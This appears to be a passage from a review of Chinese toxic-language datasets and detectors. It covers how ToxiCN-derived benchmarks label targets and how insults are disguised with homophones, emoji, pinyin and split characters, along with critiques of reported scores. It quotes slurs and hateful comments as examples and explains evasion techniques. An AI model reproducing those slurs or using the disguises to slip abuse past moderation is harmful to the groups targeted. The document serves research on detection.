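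A language model represents each character as a list of numbers, called an embedding. To give the models its lexicon, the team also added a second, lightly weighted embedding that encodes whether the character is part of a listed insult and, if so, which group the insult attacks. RoBERTa improved by 0.3 points at detecting whether a comment was toxic, which is within its variation between training runs, and by 1.0 point at identifying the type of expression.

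Later models have improved on these scores only slightly. *ToxiTrace* (Li, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 82.8 for RoBERTa trained on ToxiCN, and the best of the new methods scored one point higher. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger language model not trained on the dataset, scored 64.1. Its precision was 0.77 but its recall only 0.36, so it missed nearly two thirds of the toxic comments.

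ToxiCN's unusual rules explain part of that gap. A model that follows an ordinary idea of toxicity may well label comments as non-toxic when they condemn discrimination or swear about a lost match. But these two categories, reporting and general offence, make up only 27% of the toxic comments. If the test set has the same mixture, DeepSeek also missed many comments that most people would call hateful.

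### Marking who is attacked, and with which words

ToxiCN's labels apply to whole comments. A comment with two targets gets both group labels, but nothing links each group to the words that attack it. STATE ToxiCN, which Bai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *STATE ToxiCN*, built to fill this gap, has annotators mark spans, or stretches of text. Each record has four parts, which the team calls a quadruple: the target, the argument (what the comment asserts about the target), the group and whether the pair is hateful. One comment mocks Chinese women for chasing foreigners and black people for being less than human. It yields two quadruples:

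- 这些女的 ("these women"), 媚外 ("fawning on foreigners"), sexism, hateful
- 黑人 ("black people"), 没进化完全 ("not fully evolved"), racism, hateful

The team kept 8,029 of the 12,011 ToxiCN comments. They dropped any shorter than 5 or longer than 500 characters, along with advertisements, garbled text and comments with no clear target and argument. *Fine-Grained Chinese Hate Speech Understanding* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory, gives the example of a comment from someone who has always wanted to see the snow in the Northeast.

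This changed the mix of posts, from 47% hate speech in ToxiCN to 62% containing hateful content in STATE ToxiCN. If all the hateful posts came from ToxiCN's hate class, the team kept 88% of that class and only 48% of everything else. A detector needs examples of harmless mentions of a region, such as the comment about snow, or it may learn to associate the region's name with hate.

Sixteen annotators from nine provinces labelled the texts, with at least two for each text, and experts settled serious disputes. The kappas for agreement were 0.65 for the target, 0.61 for the argument, 0.68 for hateful or not and 0.75 for the group. Agreement was lowest for arguments because it is often unclear where a Chinese phrase begins and ends. As in ToxiCN, the team discarded the group label when annotators disagreed about the question before it, which raises the kappa for the group.

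STATE ToxiCN also labels personal insults differently. "No one will ever like you, you idiot" would be general offensive language in ToxiCN, and therefore toxic, but STATE ToxiCN marks it "non-hate" because it attacks no group. A detector that scores well on STATE ToxiCN may still miss personal insults.

Naming the target resolves some of the confusion over comments that report what others say. *SPAR-Hate* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comment claiming that Beijingers are the ones who spread the story about Henan people and manhole covers. STATE ToxiCN's annotators marked Beijingers as the target and the accusation against them as the argument, so a reader can see that they judged the comment to be an attack on Beijingers.

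Other labels remain debatable despite their detail. In another of Lyu and colleagues' examples, a commenter listing first impressions of several regions says the Northeast has one of the world's lowest birth rates, and the annotators marked this remark as hateful. ToxiCN's label for the whole comment would have hidden this decision, but the marked span lets other researchers see it and disagree.

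### Scores that depend on boundaries

Bai and colleagues split the posts into 6,424 for training and 1,605 for testing, and scored the models' quadruples in two ways. A hard match requires every part to be identical to the annotators' version. A soft match requires the right group and hateful label, but accepts a target or argument that is at least 50% similar. *Overview of CCL25-Eval Task 10* (Lu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines similarity as 2M / (length of the prediction + length of the correct span), where M is the number of characters the two share in the same order. If a model answers 没进化完全的, with one extra character, instead of 没进化完全, the similarity is 2 × 5 / (6 + 5), or 0.91, which counts as a soft match but not a hard one.

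The table shows F1 scores out of 100. The team trained three of the models on the dataset and gave the other three only an instruction and two examples.

| Model | Target, hard | Target, soft | Whole quadruple, hard | Whole quadruple, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, trained | 64.1 | 73.7 | 24.3 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 64.0 | 74.6 | 23.7 | 47.0 |
| ShieldGemma-9B, trained | 63.4 | 74.3 | 23.5 | 47.1 |
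| DeepSeek-v3, two examples | 48.2 | 59.3 | 11.5 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4o, two examples | 46.9 | 58.2 | 9.0 | 23.3 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet, two examples | 37.6 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 22.5 |

Most of the difficulty lies in finding the spans. LLaMA3-8B scored 31.6 on exact pairs of target and argument, and 27.0 when the hateful label also had to be right, so it usually judged the hate correctly once it had found the spans. For arguments alone, it scored 36.7 on hard matches and 70.8 on soft ones. Human annotators also disagreed most about arguments, so some of these errors are probably defensible choices about where an argument ends.

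Newer models also struggle. In August 2026 Lyu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro a few examples and left the group out of the task, which makes it easier. The models scored 10.6 and 10.8 on hard matches and about 31 on soft ones. On the same three parts in the earlier study, GPT-4o had scored 13.2 and 35.7, and LLaMA3-8B, after training, had scored 27.0 and 51.6. The prompts differed, so this does not show that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-4o, but it does suggest that general ability helps less on this benchmark than training on the annotators' conventions.

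The same team also had a model judge each passage in three roles (a victim, a moderator and a bystander who knows the local culture) and then choose among the answers. This raised GPT-5.4's hard-match score to 13.3. The most common remaining error was an argument that was too long, which scores zero under exact matching. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also report that language models often fail to meet the benchmark's strict boundaries.

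A low score on STATE ToxiCN is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot recognise hate speech. But untrained models also have low soft scores, so boundaries do not fully explain the low results.

### The study of hateful slang

While labelling, the annotators kept a shared document of slang, which became a lexicon of 830 terms. Unlike ToxiCN's list, it explains each term and lists the groups the term usually attacks. It includes 坦克 ("tank"), an insult for larger women, and "4000+", which stands for a curse on someone's whole family because the digits sound like it.

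Bai and colleagues also scored the models on only the 502 test posts that contain such slang. The fine-tuned models mostly did worse. LLaMA3-8B fell from 24.3 to 19.8 on hard matches for whole quadruples. Models that weren't fine-tuned mostly improved, and DeepSeek-v3 rose from 27.4 to 30.1 on soft matches. The team attributes these gains to the models' wider background knowledge, and adds that the slang term is often the target itself, which makes the target easier to find.

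The experiment cannot isolate the effect of slang, because the 502 posts differ from the others in more than vocabulary. The team says that the slang posts are more openly hateful and that many of the posts it left out contain implicit hate. A cleaner test would compare the same posts with and without their slang.

In the follow-up, Bai and colleagues tested how well models could find and explain the coded terms. DeepSeek-v3 found 64% of them exactly and GPT-4o found 31%, the lowest of six models. To assess the explanations, they had GPT-4o choose between a model's explanation and a human's for 100 cases. It chose DeepSeek-v3's in 73% of comparisons. The figure was lower for terms disguised by sound or shape (64%) than for terms with a hidden meaning (77%), which makes sense, since a model has to decode the disguise first. GPT-4o was an odd choice of judge because it was the worst at finding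 the terms and its safety restrictions had stopped it from explaining them itself.

The same paper reports that training Qwen2.5-7B only on the lexicon of insults raised its recall on COLD from 0.51 to 0.88 but lowered its precision from 0.80 to 0.60. Training on the lexicon and then on COLD gave an accuracy of 76.2%, one percentage point more than training on COLD alone.

### What the second labelling inherits

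Because STATE ToxiCN relabels existing comments, every post still comes from Zhihu or Tieba, dates from June 2021 to November 2022 and concerns one of the four original topics. The slang lexicon has the same limits, so it probably lacks terms that appeared later or circulate mainly on Weibo or RedNote. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it may not cover emerging slang.

The team checked ToxiCN's existing labels but did not publish how many they changed. That count would have shown how far a second group of trained annotators agreed with the first.

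Reuse also lets answers leak from one dataset to the other. In 2025 the laboratory ran a shared task, a competition on a common dataset, at the China National Conference on Computational Linguistics. More than 300 teams registered, and 100 submitted valid results. After the preliminary round, the organisers noticed that some teams had trained their models on ToxiCN, which contains the test comments along with their toxic labels and target groups. The organisers banned ToxiCN for the final.

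The effect on the results is unclear. The preliminary leader's average of hard and soft F1 fell from 39.1 to 35.0 in the final, while the winner, a team from East China Normal University, rose from 35.5 to 36.4. The two rounds used different test posts, which could account for changes of this size. The winning score was only about a point above Qwen2.5-7B's average of 35.4 in the table, which comes from a third set of test posts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who came second, report an average of 37.5 for a system that retrieves similar training posts as examples and takes a vote over repeated answers.

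The ban covered only what the teams did themselves. ToxiCN has been public since 2023, so it may already be in the training data of language models that learned from web text. The same risk applies to other datasets built from these comments, including ToxiCloakCN and CNTP, which use ToxiCN because of its detailed labels.

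## ToxiCloakCN and HED-COLD: homophones and emoji inserted by rule

Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) built *ToxiCloakCN* with a program that swapped characters in ToxiCN comments for homophones or emoji, so they had each comment in both plain and disguised form.

### How the program disguises a comment

The team began with a "base" set of 4,582 undisguised comments. Of these, 2,293 are toxic and contain a word from ToxiCN's lexicon of insults, so the set excludes hostile comments that use no listed term. The other 2,289 are harmless, but the team preferred ones that also contain a listed word, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by spotting swearwords. Race is the largest topic, with 1,769 comments, and region the smallest, with 671, of which only 207 are offensive.

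The team then made two altered versions of the set:

- **Homophones.** The program replaces every listed insult with characters that sound alike, taken from a public dictionary. It then replaces 30% of the characters in each sentence at random, to imitate typing errors. The team found that a higher rate made sentences unintelligible and a lower one changed too little.
- **Emoji.** The program replaces every listed insult with an emoji, such as a skull for "die", and then does the same to 30% of the remaining words. If no emoji matches a word's meaning, it uses one that matches the sound. The obscenity 操 (*cào*) becomes a plant, because 草 (*cǎo*) means "grass".

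In the team's example, 河南人太贱 (*Hénán rén tài jiàn*, "Henan people are too mean") becomes 贺楠仁肽键 (*hè nán rén tài jiàn*), whose last two characters mean "peptide bond".

Harmless comments go through the same process, so a detector can't use odd spellings to tell which comments are offensive. The altered comments keep their ToxiCN labels, which assumes that readers can still recognise the insults. Two Chinese speakers explained a selection of altered comments and understood them well, but the team report no such check on the whole set.

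To see whether the disguises looked realistic, the team collected five posts from Tieba by hand. In one, the writer put 私人 (*sīrén*, "private") for 死人 (*sǐrén*, "dead person"). In another, a horse emoji stood for 妈 ("mother"), because "horse" is *mǎ* and "mother" is *mā*. The team judged that random replacement brought its texts closer to these posts than disguising the insults alone did. Five posts are weak evidence for that, and in most of them the writer altered only the sensitive words, whereas the program also alters words that nobody has a reason to hide, such as 好 ("good").

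### What the disguises cost

The team tested GPT-4o without fine-tuning, three smaller language models that they fine-tuned on COLD, and COLDetector, the BERT model from the COLD project. The table gives macro F1 when the instruction was in Chinese and contained only the comment. It has two sets of results because Xiao and colleagues posted a preprint in June 2024 and revised the scores for the conference version that November.

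| Detector | Undisguised | Homophones, preprint | Homophones, final | Emoji, preprint | Emoji, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.638 | 0.754 | 0.660 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.650 | 0.640 | 0.631 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.547 | 0.649 | 0.636 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.599 | 0.649 | 0.615 |
| COLDetector | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.566 | 0.615 | 0.622 |

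GPT-4o's score drops by 7 points with homophones in the preprint and by 16 in the final version, most likely because the procedure changed. The preprint describes only the 30% replacement, while in the final version the program first disguises every listed insult, which hides the strongest evidence that a comment is offensive.

The final emoji scores are less certain. The final table lists GPT-4o's loss as 5.28%, which fits a fall from 0.796 to the preprint's 0.754, not to the 0.660 printed beside it. The same mismatch affects all four language models, so the team probably updated the scores but not the percentages. The scores also don't show which disguise is harder. With an English instruction, GPT-4o scored higher on homophones (0.677) than on emoji (0.610), but with a Chinese instruction it scored higher on emoji.

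COLDetector scored poorly even on undisguised comments, with a macro F1 of 0.625 on a balanced set where random guessing gives about 0.5. ToxiCN's annotators counted untargeted swearing and reports of other people's prejudice as toxic, and COLD's mostly did not. The harmless half of the base set is also full of insulting words. Homophones then lower COLDetector's score by 6 points. The team find GPT-4o's decline more worrying because people expect more of a strong model, but both detectors lose about half of their advantage over guessing.

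Some errors on the altered comments have little to do with the alteration. In one comment that uses 奇趣蛋 ("Kinder Surprise egg"), a slur for overweight women, the program changed only the last character, 好, to 号. GPT-4o took the comment for a remark about chocolate eggs, and would probably have done the same with the original. It correctly called another comment offensive, but because it misread a disguised phrase as a reference to domestic violence. Emoji caused a clearer failure. In a comment wishing a bad death on men who fawn over women, the program turned 好死 (*hǎo sǐ*, "a good death") into the English word "house". The human readers worked out the meaning, but GPT-4o recognized only some emoji and a word about a building.

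The team also found that disguise barely changed the smaller models' error rates on regional insults, and suggested this was because COLD contains little regional content. That explanation is doubtful, since region is one of COLD's three topics.

### The word list's strange score

The preprint also tests a word list that flags any comment containing a term from ToxiCN's lexicon. It scored 0.300 on the undisguised comments and 0.003 on the homophones. The first score is lower than the selection of comments can explain. The team filled both halves of the set with listed words as far as they could, so the list should wrongly flag harmless comments. But it should also catch all 2,293 toxic comments, because the team chose them for containing its words. Even if it flagged every harmless comment too, its macro F1 would be 0.333.

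The list should do much better. Lu and colleagues counted only 1,162 harmless comments in all of ToxiCN that contain a listed term. If the ToxiCloakCN team used the same lexicon, at least 1,127 of their 2,289 harmless comments contain no listed term. The list would then score about 0.73 or higher, beating every detector in the table except GPT-4o.

The 0.003 is just as odd, because a list that flagged nothing would score 0.333, and a macro F1 near zero means getting almost every comment wrong. The team may have used a different measure for this row. The final version of the paper omits the row but still describes the method.

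The selection therefore gives a shortcut to any detector that knows the lexicon, because a plain comment with no listed word is always harmless. The shortcut disappears once the program has replaced every listed word, which may explain part of the fall in a detector's score. Real comments don't offer this shortcut, because many are hostile without using a listed insult.

### The same syllables

The team also gave the models the comments in pinyin instead of characters. LLaMA-3-8B scored 0.637 with an English instruction and 0.634 with a Chinese one, and Mistral-7B scored 0.622 and 0.613. Each score was the same for the undisguised and homophone versions because the substitution rule keeps the toneless pinyin unchanged. For example, 河南人太贱 and 贺楠仁肽键 are both *he nan ren tai jian*, so the model receives the same letters for both.

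The match is not perfect for every model. In the final version, GPT-4o fell from 0.741 to 0.665 with the Chinese instruction, and the team do not explain why. Some characters have more than one reading, which could change the pinyin, but that would have affected LLaMA and Mistral too.

A rule that keeps the syllables is easy to reverse. A moderator could convert comments to toneless pinyin and look up the pinyin of known insults. This is the weakness that Guo and colleagues had in mind when they called such substitutions predictable. (They also dispute the ToxiCloakCN team's finding that adding pinyin to the comment does not help a model.)

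### Putting the original words back

Paired originals also make it possible to test whether software can undo a disguise. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, treated ToxiCloakCN's plain comments as an answer key and asked methods to restore the insults in the homophone version. Their own method needs no training and works in two stages:

1. It compares every stretch of the comment with a lexicon of insults. Two characters match if they share a toneless pinyin, or if they differ only by a common regional confusion, such as *n* for *l* or *z* for *zh*.
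2. A language model estimates how probable the sentence is with and without each replacement. The method makes the replacement that raises the probability most, recalculates, and stops when no replacement helps.

The second stage is needed because many innocent words sound like insults. 干净 (*gānjìng*, "clean") sounds like 杠精 (*gàngjīng*, "troll"), but "troll" makes little sense in a sentence about a clean room. The team counted a comment as restored only if the method corrected every disguised character and changed nothing else. On that measure, the first stage alone had an F1 of 2.8 out of 100, GPT-4o had 16.0 and the full method had 70.0.

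The method would probably score below 70.0 on real comments. It finds listed insults by matching their toneless pinyin, and ToxiCloakCN's program had disguised listed insults by substituting characters with the same toneless pinyin. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method restores known terms and cannot discover new slang, and they left emoji out of their main results. Still, running this test on the RedNote comments in PCR-ToxiCN would require someone to first write out what each comment means.

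### HED-COLD: disguises from an input method

Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, used COLD's much larger stock of labelled comments to build a second disguised dataset, HED-COLD. It has 10,000 sentences, 5,113 of them offensive, split into 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. The sentences cover COLD's three topics and contain no emoji.

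The team built their dictionary of substitutes with Google's Chinese input method, which turns keystrokes into characters and offers a list of candidates. They took up to three candidates for each word, using both pinyin and wubi, a system for typing characters by their shape. This imitates how people produce substitutions, since a writer who types *feiwu* for 废物 ("worthless trash") may see 飞舞 ("to flutter") in the same list.

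The program inserts the substitutes and can then reorder the clauses. One of the team's examples calls a person from Hunan useless and a "stupid pig" (蠢猪, *chǔnzhū*). The altered version replaces "stupid pig" with "spring bamboo" (春竹, *chūnzhú*) and moves the insult to the front of the sentence. Reordering adds variety, but the two versions can then differ in more than spelling. Unlike in ToxiCloakCN's homophone version, a change in score then no longer measures the effect of homophones alone.

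Finally, the team used a model to score how similar each altered sentence was in meaning to its original, and discarded those that scored below 0.6. People then checked a random 10% of the remaining pairs and found that about 96% of the sampled pairs had kept their meaning and tone.

Automatic substitution can change what a sentence means. One COLD comment attacks male chauvinists for their hostility to feminism. In the altered version, the program replaced the last character of 女权 ("feminism") with 拳 ("fist"), a mocking spelling that someone with the writer's opinion would be unlikely to use.

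The filter may also have made HED-COLD easy, because a disguise that confuses the similarity model is likely to confuse a detector as well, so the filter tends to remove the hardest examples. Consistent with this, BERT trained on ordinary COLD comments was 81.5% accurate on COLD's test set and 80.7% on HED-COLD's. The two test sets are not strictly paired, but the drop is much smaller than COLDetector's on ToxiCloakCN.

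### Training on the pairs

HED-COLD is more useful as training material. Wu and colleagues mixed its 7,000 training sentences with COLD's 25,726 to train a model. The model first learns to judge and interpret an original sentence, and is then trained to give the altered version the same judgement and interpretation. In the end it only has to output 0 or 1. The table shows accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

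| Model | COLD test, trained on COLD | COLD test, trained on both | HED-COLD test, trained on COLD | HED-COLD test, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.3% | 82.1% | 52.4% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 82.7% | 72.3% | 85.8% |
| BERT | 81.5% | 82.2% | 80.7% | 82.8% |
| RoBERTa | 82.4% | 83.8% | 81.4% | 83.7% |

Only the two Qwen models improved by a large amount, and both had done worse than BERT with the same training data. Qwen2.5-3B had been flagging nearly everything as offensive. BERT's gain on COLD is within its variation between runs, and RoBERTa's F1 on COLD fell slightly, from 0.796 to 0.792.

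The reported rise in Qwen2.5-7B's F1 on COLD, from 0.679 to 0.848, seems to compare scores for two different classes. The final precision is 0.892 and the final recall is 0.810. Because COLD's test set is 60.4% inoffensive, accuracy would be 88.6% if those two figures described the offensive class. The reported accuracy is 82.7%, which fits if they describe the inoffensive class, whereas the earlier figures for the same model fit the offensive class. The true final F1 for offensive comments is probably about 0.79, much the same as BERT's.

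Homophones also account for only part of the improvement. When the team left out the word substitutions but kept the rest of the procedure, Qwen2.5-7B was 80.2% accurate on HED-COLD, compared with 72.3% after training on COLD alone and 85.8% with the full procedure. More than half of the gain therefore came from the extra, reworded training sentences, without any homophones.

ToxiCloakCN gives a better test, because some of its comments come from Tieba, which COLD does not cover, and its disguises come from another dictionary. The team evaluated six models on it:

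| Model | Homophones, trained on COLD | Homophones, trained on both | Undisguised, trained on COLD | Undisguised, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLDetector | 0.566 | 0.658 | 0.625 | 0.647 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.599 | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.547 | 0.718 | 0.691 | 0.704 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.650 | 0.719 | 0.700 | 0.712 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.603 | 0.705 | 0.688 | 0.697 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.624 | 0.725 | 0.693 | 0.701 |

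Scores on homophones rise by 7 to 17 points, which recovers all of the loss caused by the disguise. Scores on plain comments hardly change, and even the best, 0.712, is well below the 0.796 that GPT-4o reached without training. Training on homophones can teach a model to recognise this kind of substitution, but it cannot resolve the difference between how COLD and ToxiCN define offence.

All six models also did slightly better on the disguised comments than on the plain ones. This is odd, since a disguise adds no information about whether a comment is offensive. The team treat the improvement as a sign of robustness.

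In the team's examples of errors, the trained model missed 职腩癌, a disguise of 直男癌 ("straight-man cancer"), an insult for chauvinistic men. It also flagged a harmless comment about East Asians' taste in faces, in which the program had altered the words for "East Asians" and "baby fat". The team think the model had become too sensitive to disguised words about race. They acknowledge that their rules and dictionaries may not cover the variety of real substitutions.

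### AugCOLD: a million texts without human labels

A dataset can be far larger when a program also does the labelling. In *Enhancing Offensive Language Detection with Data Augmentation and Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2023) built AugCOLD, a collection of about 1.09 million texts for training detectors. AugCOLD does not deal with disguised language, and only 254,000 of its texts are synthetic. The team produced those by giving language models two sample comments at a time and asking for more. Another 716,000 came from existing collections of Weibo posts and film reviews, sampled using COLDetector's scores to include both clear and doubtful cases. The last 120,000 came from Weibo, Zhihu and similar sites, mostly through a search for 2,600 sensitive words.

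Six detectors, called teachers, labelled these texts without human annotators, each estimating how likely a text was to be offensive. The team had trained two of them on COLD and CDial-Bias, three on English datasets translated into Chinese, and one on everything combined. A new detector, the student, then learned from their estimates, a technique called knowledge distillation. Training on estimates instead of yes-or-no labels preserves the teachers' uncertainty about a text, but the student can also learn any mistake that most of the teachers share. AugCOLD is therefore useful for training but not as a benchmark, because a high score on it would only show agreement with the six teachers.

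The team tested the student model on comments with human labels from COLD, CDial-Bias and SWSR, and on 200 synthetic texts labelled by hand. Its average accuracy was 79.6%, and further training on the labelled datasets raised this to 80.2%. On 1,315 deliberately difficult comments, such as veiled insults and replies that condemn prejudice, the improved student model was 63.5% accurate, four percentage points better than a detector trained on COLD alone.

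For one of the teachers, the team rechecked COLD's semi-automatic training labels and corrected the obvious errors. This raised average accuracy across the same four test sets from 73.0% to 76.9%, although more than half of the rise came from the 200 synthetic texts. Learning from a million more texts and six teachers added another 2.8 points.

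## CNTP: eight kinds of disguise generated by a pipeline

ToxiCloakCN and HED-COLD disguise insults mostly with characters that sound alike, while CNTP covers eight ways to hide a word in Chinese writing. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University, Nanyang Technological University and the security company Qihoo 360 built it for *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* to find out which disguises confuse language models.

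### From ToxiCN to 20,087 disguised texts

The team generated the dataset in four steps:

1. They took 2,533 toxic and 2,696 non-toxic comments from ToxiCN.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked out the toxic words in each toxic comment. Human annotators judged 98.6% of its choices correct.
3. A program altered those words in eight different ways, keeping the average share of altered characters below 30%.
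4. Four native speakers, two with degrees in literature and two in engineering, rated how readable the results were on a scale from 1 to 5. The team dropped any text that scored below 3.

This left 20,087 texts. If every toxic comment went through all eight kinds of disguise, the team started with 20,264, so the readability check removed 177, or less than 1%. That is surprisingly few, because two of the eight kinds had an average rating of only 3.5. Either the ratings varied very little or the annotators rated only a sample.

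The 98.6% comes from annotators who looked at words GPT-4o-mini had already highlighted and judged whether the choice was right, which is easier than finding the words unaided. STATE ToxiCN's annotators, who marked the passages themselves, often disagreed about them. The figure is good evidence that the program disguised the right words, but weaker evidence that the marks can serve as a standard for other work. Li and colleagues have since used the marks that way, to test how well their detector finds the toxic words in these 2,533 comments.

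A program can only disguise an insult that depends on a particular word, so the method suits open abuse better than the veiled hostility that makes up much of ToxiCN. The sample also seems to have been easy to classify. DeepSeek-V3 flagged 83% of the unaltered toxic comments and 2.2% of the unaltered harmless ones. On ToxiCN's ordinary test set, the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 caught only 36% of the toxic comments and, by Li and colleagues' figures, flagged about 12% of the harmless ones. The instructions may have differed, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

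### Nine models and eight disguises

Three of the disguises are based on shape. The program replaces a character with one that looks similar, splits it into its parts (树, "tree", would become 木又寸), or writes it in the traditional form used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Another three are based on sound and replace characters with homophones, full pinyin or the first letter of each pinyin syllable. The last two, which the team class as semantic, reorder the characters or replace them with emoji.

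The team tested three OpenAI models and six Chinese ones. The table gives the percentage of toxic texts the models flagged when the instruction was in Chinese.

| Disguise | Readability (1 to 5) | Average of nine models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86 | 72–92 |
| Traditional characters | 4.5 | 90 | 81–95 |
| Full pinyin | 4.4 | 79 | 60–94 |
| Changed order | 3.8 | 77 | 64–90 |
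| Emoji | 3.9 | 74 | 58–90 |
| Split characters | 3.5 | 69 | 56–83 |
| Similar-looking characters | 3.7 | 69 | 60–86 |
| Pinyin initials | 3.5 | 57 | 42–79 |
| Homophones | 4.2 | 51 | 39–68 |

Homophones caused the most detection errors, although people found them easy to read. Split characters were among the hardest disguises for people to read but caused fewer errors.

Pinyin initials are harder to judge. The team point out that SR could stand for *shā rén* ("kill someone") or *shēngrì* ("birthday"). The altered text keeps its "toxic" label even if a reader could fairly take it to mean something else.

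Traditional characters barely reduced detection, and seven of the nine models flagged more comments with them than without. GPT-4o's rate rose from 81% to 94%. The team suggests that this disguise makes models more sensitive to harmful content. A sudden change of script might make the insult easier to detect, or it might make models more likely to flag any text that mixes scripts. CNTP cannot separate the two explanations, because all of its altered texts are toxic.

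For the same reason, the scores on altered texts measure only recall. Qwen-turbo, from Alibaba, had the best average, at 86%. But the team report false-alarm figures for only GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, so it is unclear whether Qwen-turbo is better at detecting disguised offensive language or just flags more texts overall.

The paper's F1 scores don't fit its other results. GPT-4o-mini flagged 85.5% of the unaltered toxic comments and 2.7% of the harmless ones, which gives an F1 of about 0.91 on those 5,229 comments, but the paper reports 0.60. Even with the model's average detection rate on disguised texts, the F1 would be about 0.79.

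The wording of the instruction also greatly affected detection. With an English instruction, GPT-4o's detection of homophones fell from 49% to 21%. A longer Chinese instruction with more examples cut GPT-4o-mini's from 44% to 18%. The team take these drops as support for their original wording, but an instruction that flags more comments isn't necessarily better, and they give no false alarm rates for the alternatives. The original also tells the model to answer 0 if a comment is unclear and contains no insult, so a model that can't read a disguise might reasonably answer 0.

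### Ten training examples

The team then tried to improve the models, using three kinds of disguise (split characters, pinyin initials and emoji). They added ten examples of each, with explanations, to the instruction. Separately, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10, 20 or 40 examples. The table shows the percentage of texts that GPT-4o-mini flagged. False alarms are measured on the 2,696 harmless comments.

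| Method | Split characters | Pinyin initials | Emoji | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 59.0 | 50.5 | 73.5 | 2.7 |
| Examples in the instruction | 87.1 | 92.5 | 88.4 | 4.0 |
| Fine-tuned on 10 examples | 98.1 | 98.6 | 95.1 | 30.6 |
| Fine-tuned on 20 examples | 97.9 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 32.8 |
| Fine-tuned on 40 examples | 99.4 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 31.3 |
| Three-step instruction | 97.3 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 3.2 |

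Ten examples raised detection above 95% for all three disguises. They also raised the number of harmless comments the model flagged from about 73 to 825, and more examples did not lower that number.

The annotators also checked whether the fine-tuned model had interpreted the disguised words correctly. It had misread 74% of the cases with split characters, 63% of those with initials and 43% of those with emoji. The paper gives no sample sizes, but the percentages fit samples of about 30 texts or fewer, so each could easily be off by 15 points or more. Even so, the model clearly often gave the right label while misreading the disguised word. In one case where the instruction included examples, GPT-4o-mini correctly flagged a comment comparing someone to a monkey, but took the split character for "monkey" to mean "dog".

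The training settings make real learning even less likely. The team used batches of 16 and three passes through the data, so with only ten examples the model would have updated its weights about three times. Those updates could make it more inclined to answer "toxic", but they seem unlikely to teach it to read split characters.

The three-step instruction worked much better. The model looks for signs of hostility, restores any disguised words, and then judges the restored sentence. False alarms stayed close to the original rate, and misreadings were less common than with examples alone, at 48% for split characters, 39% for initials and 13% for emoji. But the instruction describes the disguises used in the test and gives sample decodings, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would handle a disguise it has not been told to expect.

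### When only insults wear a disguise

The program altered only words that GPT-4o-mini had marked as toxic. Harmless comments had no such words, so they stayed unchanged, and CNTP contains no harmless disguised texts.

If a developer trains a detector on CNTP's altered texts and its plain harmless comments, every example with a split character or a stray pair of Latin letters is labelled "toxic". The detector can get almost every training example right by flagging odd writing, without working out what the text means. The same rule scores well on a test set built the same way, and fails only on harmless sentences that are also written oddly.

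ToxiCloakCN and HED-COLD avoid this problem because their programs also altered inoffensive comments.

This shortcut does not fully explain the 31% false alarm rate, because the team measured it on undisguised comments. Some of those may already contain emoji or initials, but probably far fewer than 31%. The model seems to have simply learned to answer "toxic" more often. The team do not say how many of the ten examples were harmless. If none were, always answering "toxic" would have been correct on all ten.

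A model that has also learned to associate odd writing with toxicity would do even worse on harmless disguised texts. In one of the paper's examples, a writer uses emoji to admire someone who runs five kilometres a day and jokes that their own legs would break. The fine-tuned model classified this as toxic.

Such harmless disguises are common. *Chouxiang* (抽象, "abstract") is a style of internet writing that mixes homophones, emoji and split characters. For example, 行吧 ("that's OK") becomes 彳亍口巴 when its characters are split. The style began around 2015, partly as a way to get past censors, and many young people now use it just for fun. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language*, collected 1,099 such expressions, slightly fewer than half of them toxic, and tested whether 14 models could tell the toxic ones from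 the rest.

The most accurate model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8, was right 75% of the time. Judging by the published scores, it wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless expressions and missed 40% of the toxic ones. GPT-5.2 flagged about 37% of the harmless expressions. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged about 32% of them, compared with 12% of the harmless comments in ToxiCN. CNTP and ToxiCN differ in more than spelling, so this comparison is only weak evidence of a bias against disguised text.

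### SinoGlyphBench: altering the harmless comments too

A fairer test would use the same harmless comment with and without a disguise. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides one for disguises based on the shape of characters. It sorts 980 comments from STATE ToxiCN, CNTP and PCR-ToxiCN into four classes: hostile to a group, abusive without targeting a group, benign, and too dependent on context to judge. It counts the benign and context-dependent comments as harmless when calculating false alarms.

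They altered characters by either splitting them into parts or replacing those parts with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. For example, 加 ("add") can become カロ, two Japanese letters. In each comment, the team marked the words that decide its label, which they call anchors. They then made versions with only the anchors altered, only the rest altered, or both, and compared each with the original. They did the same with harmless comments.

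The number of characters the program can alter may differ between anchors and background, which would distort a comparison of the two. The team therefore selected a stricter group of 157 comments in which the numbers are equal.

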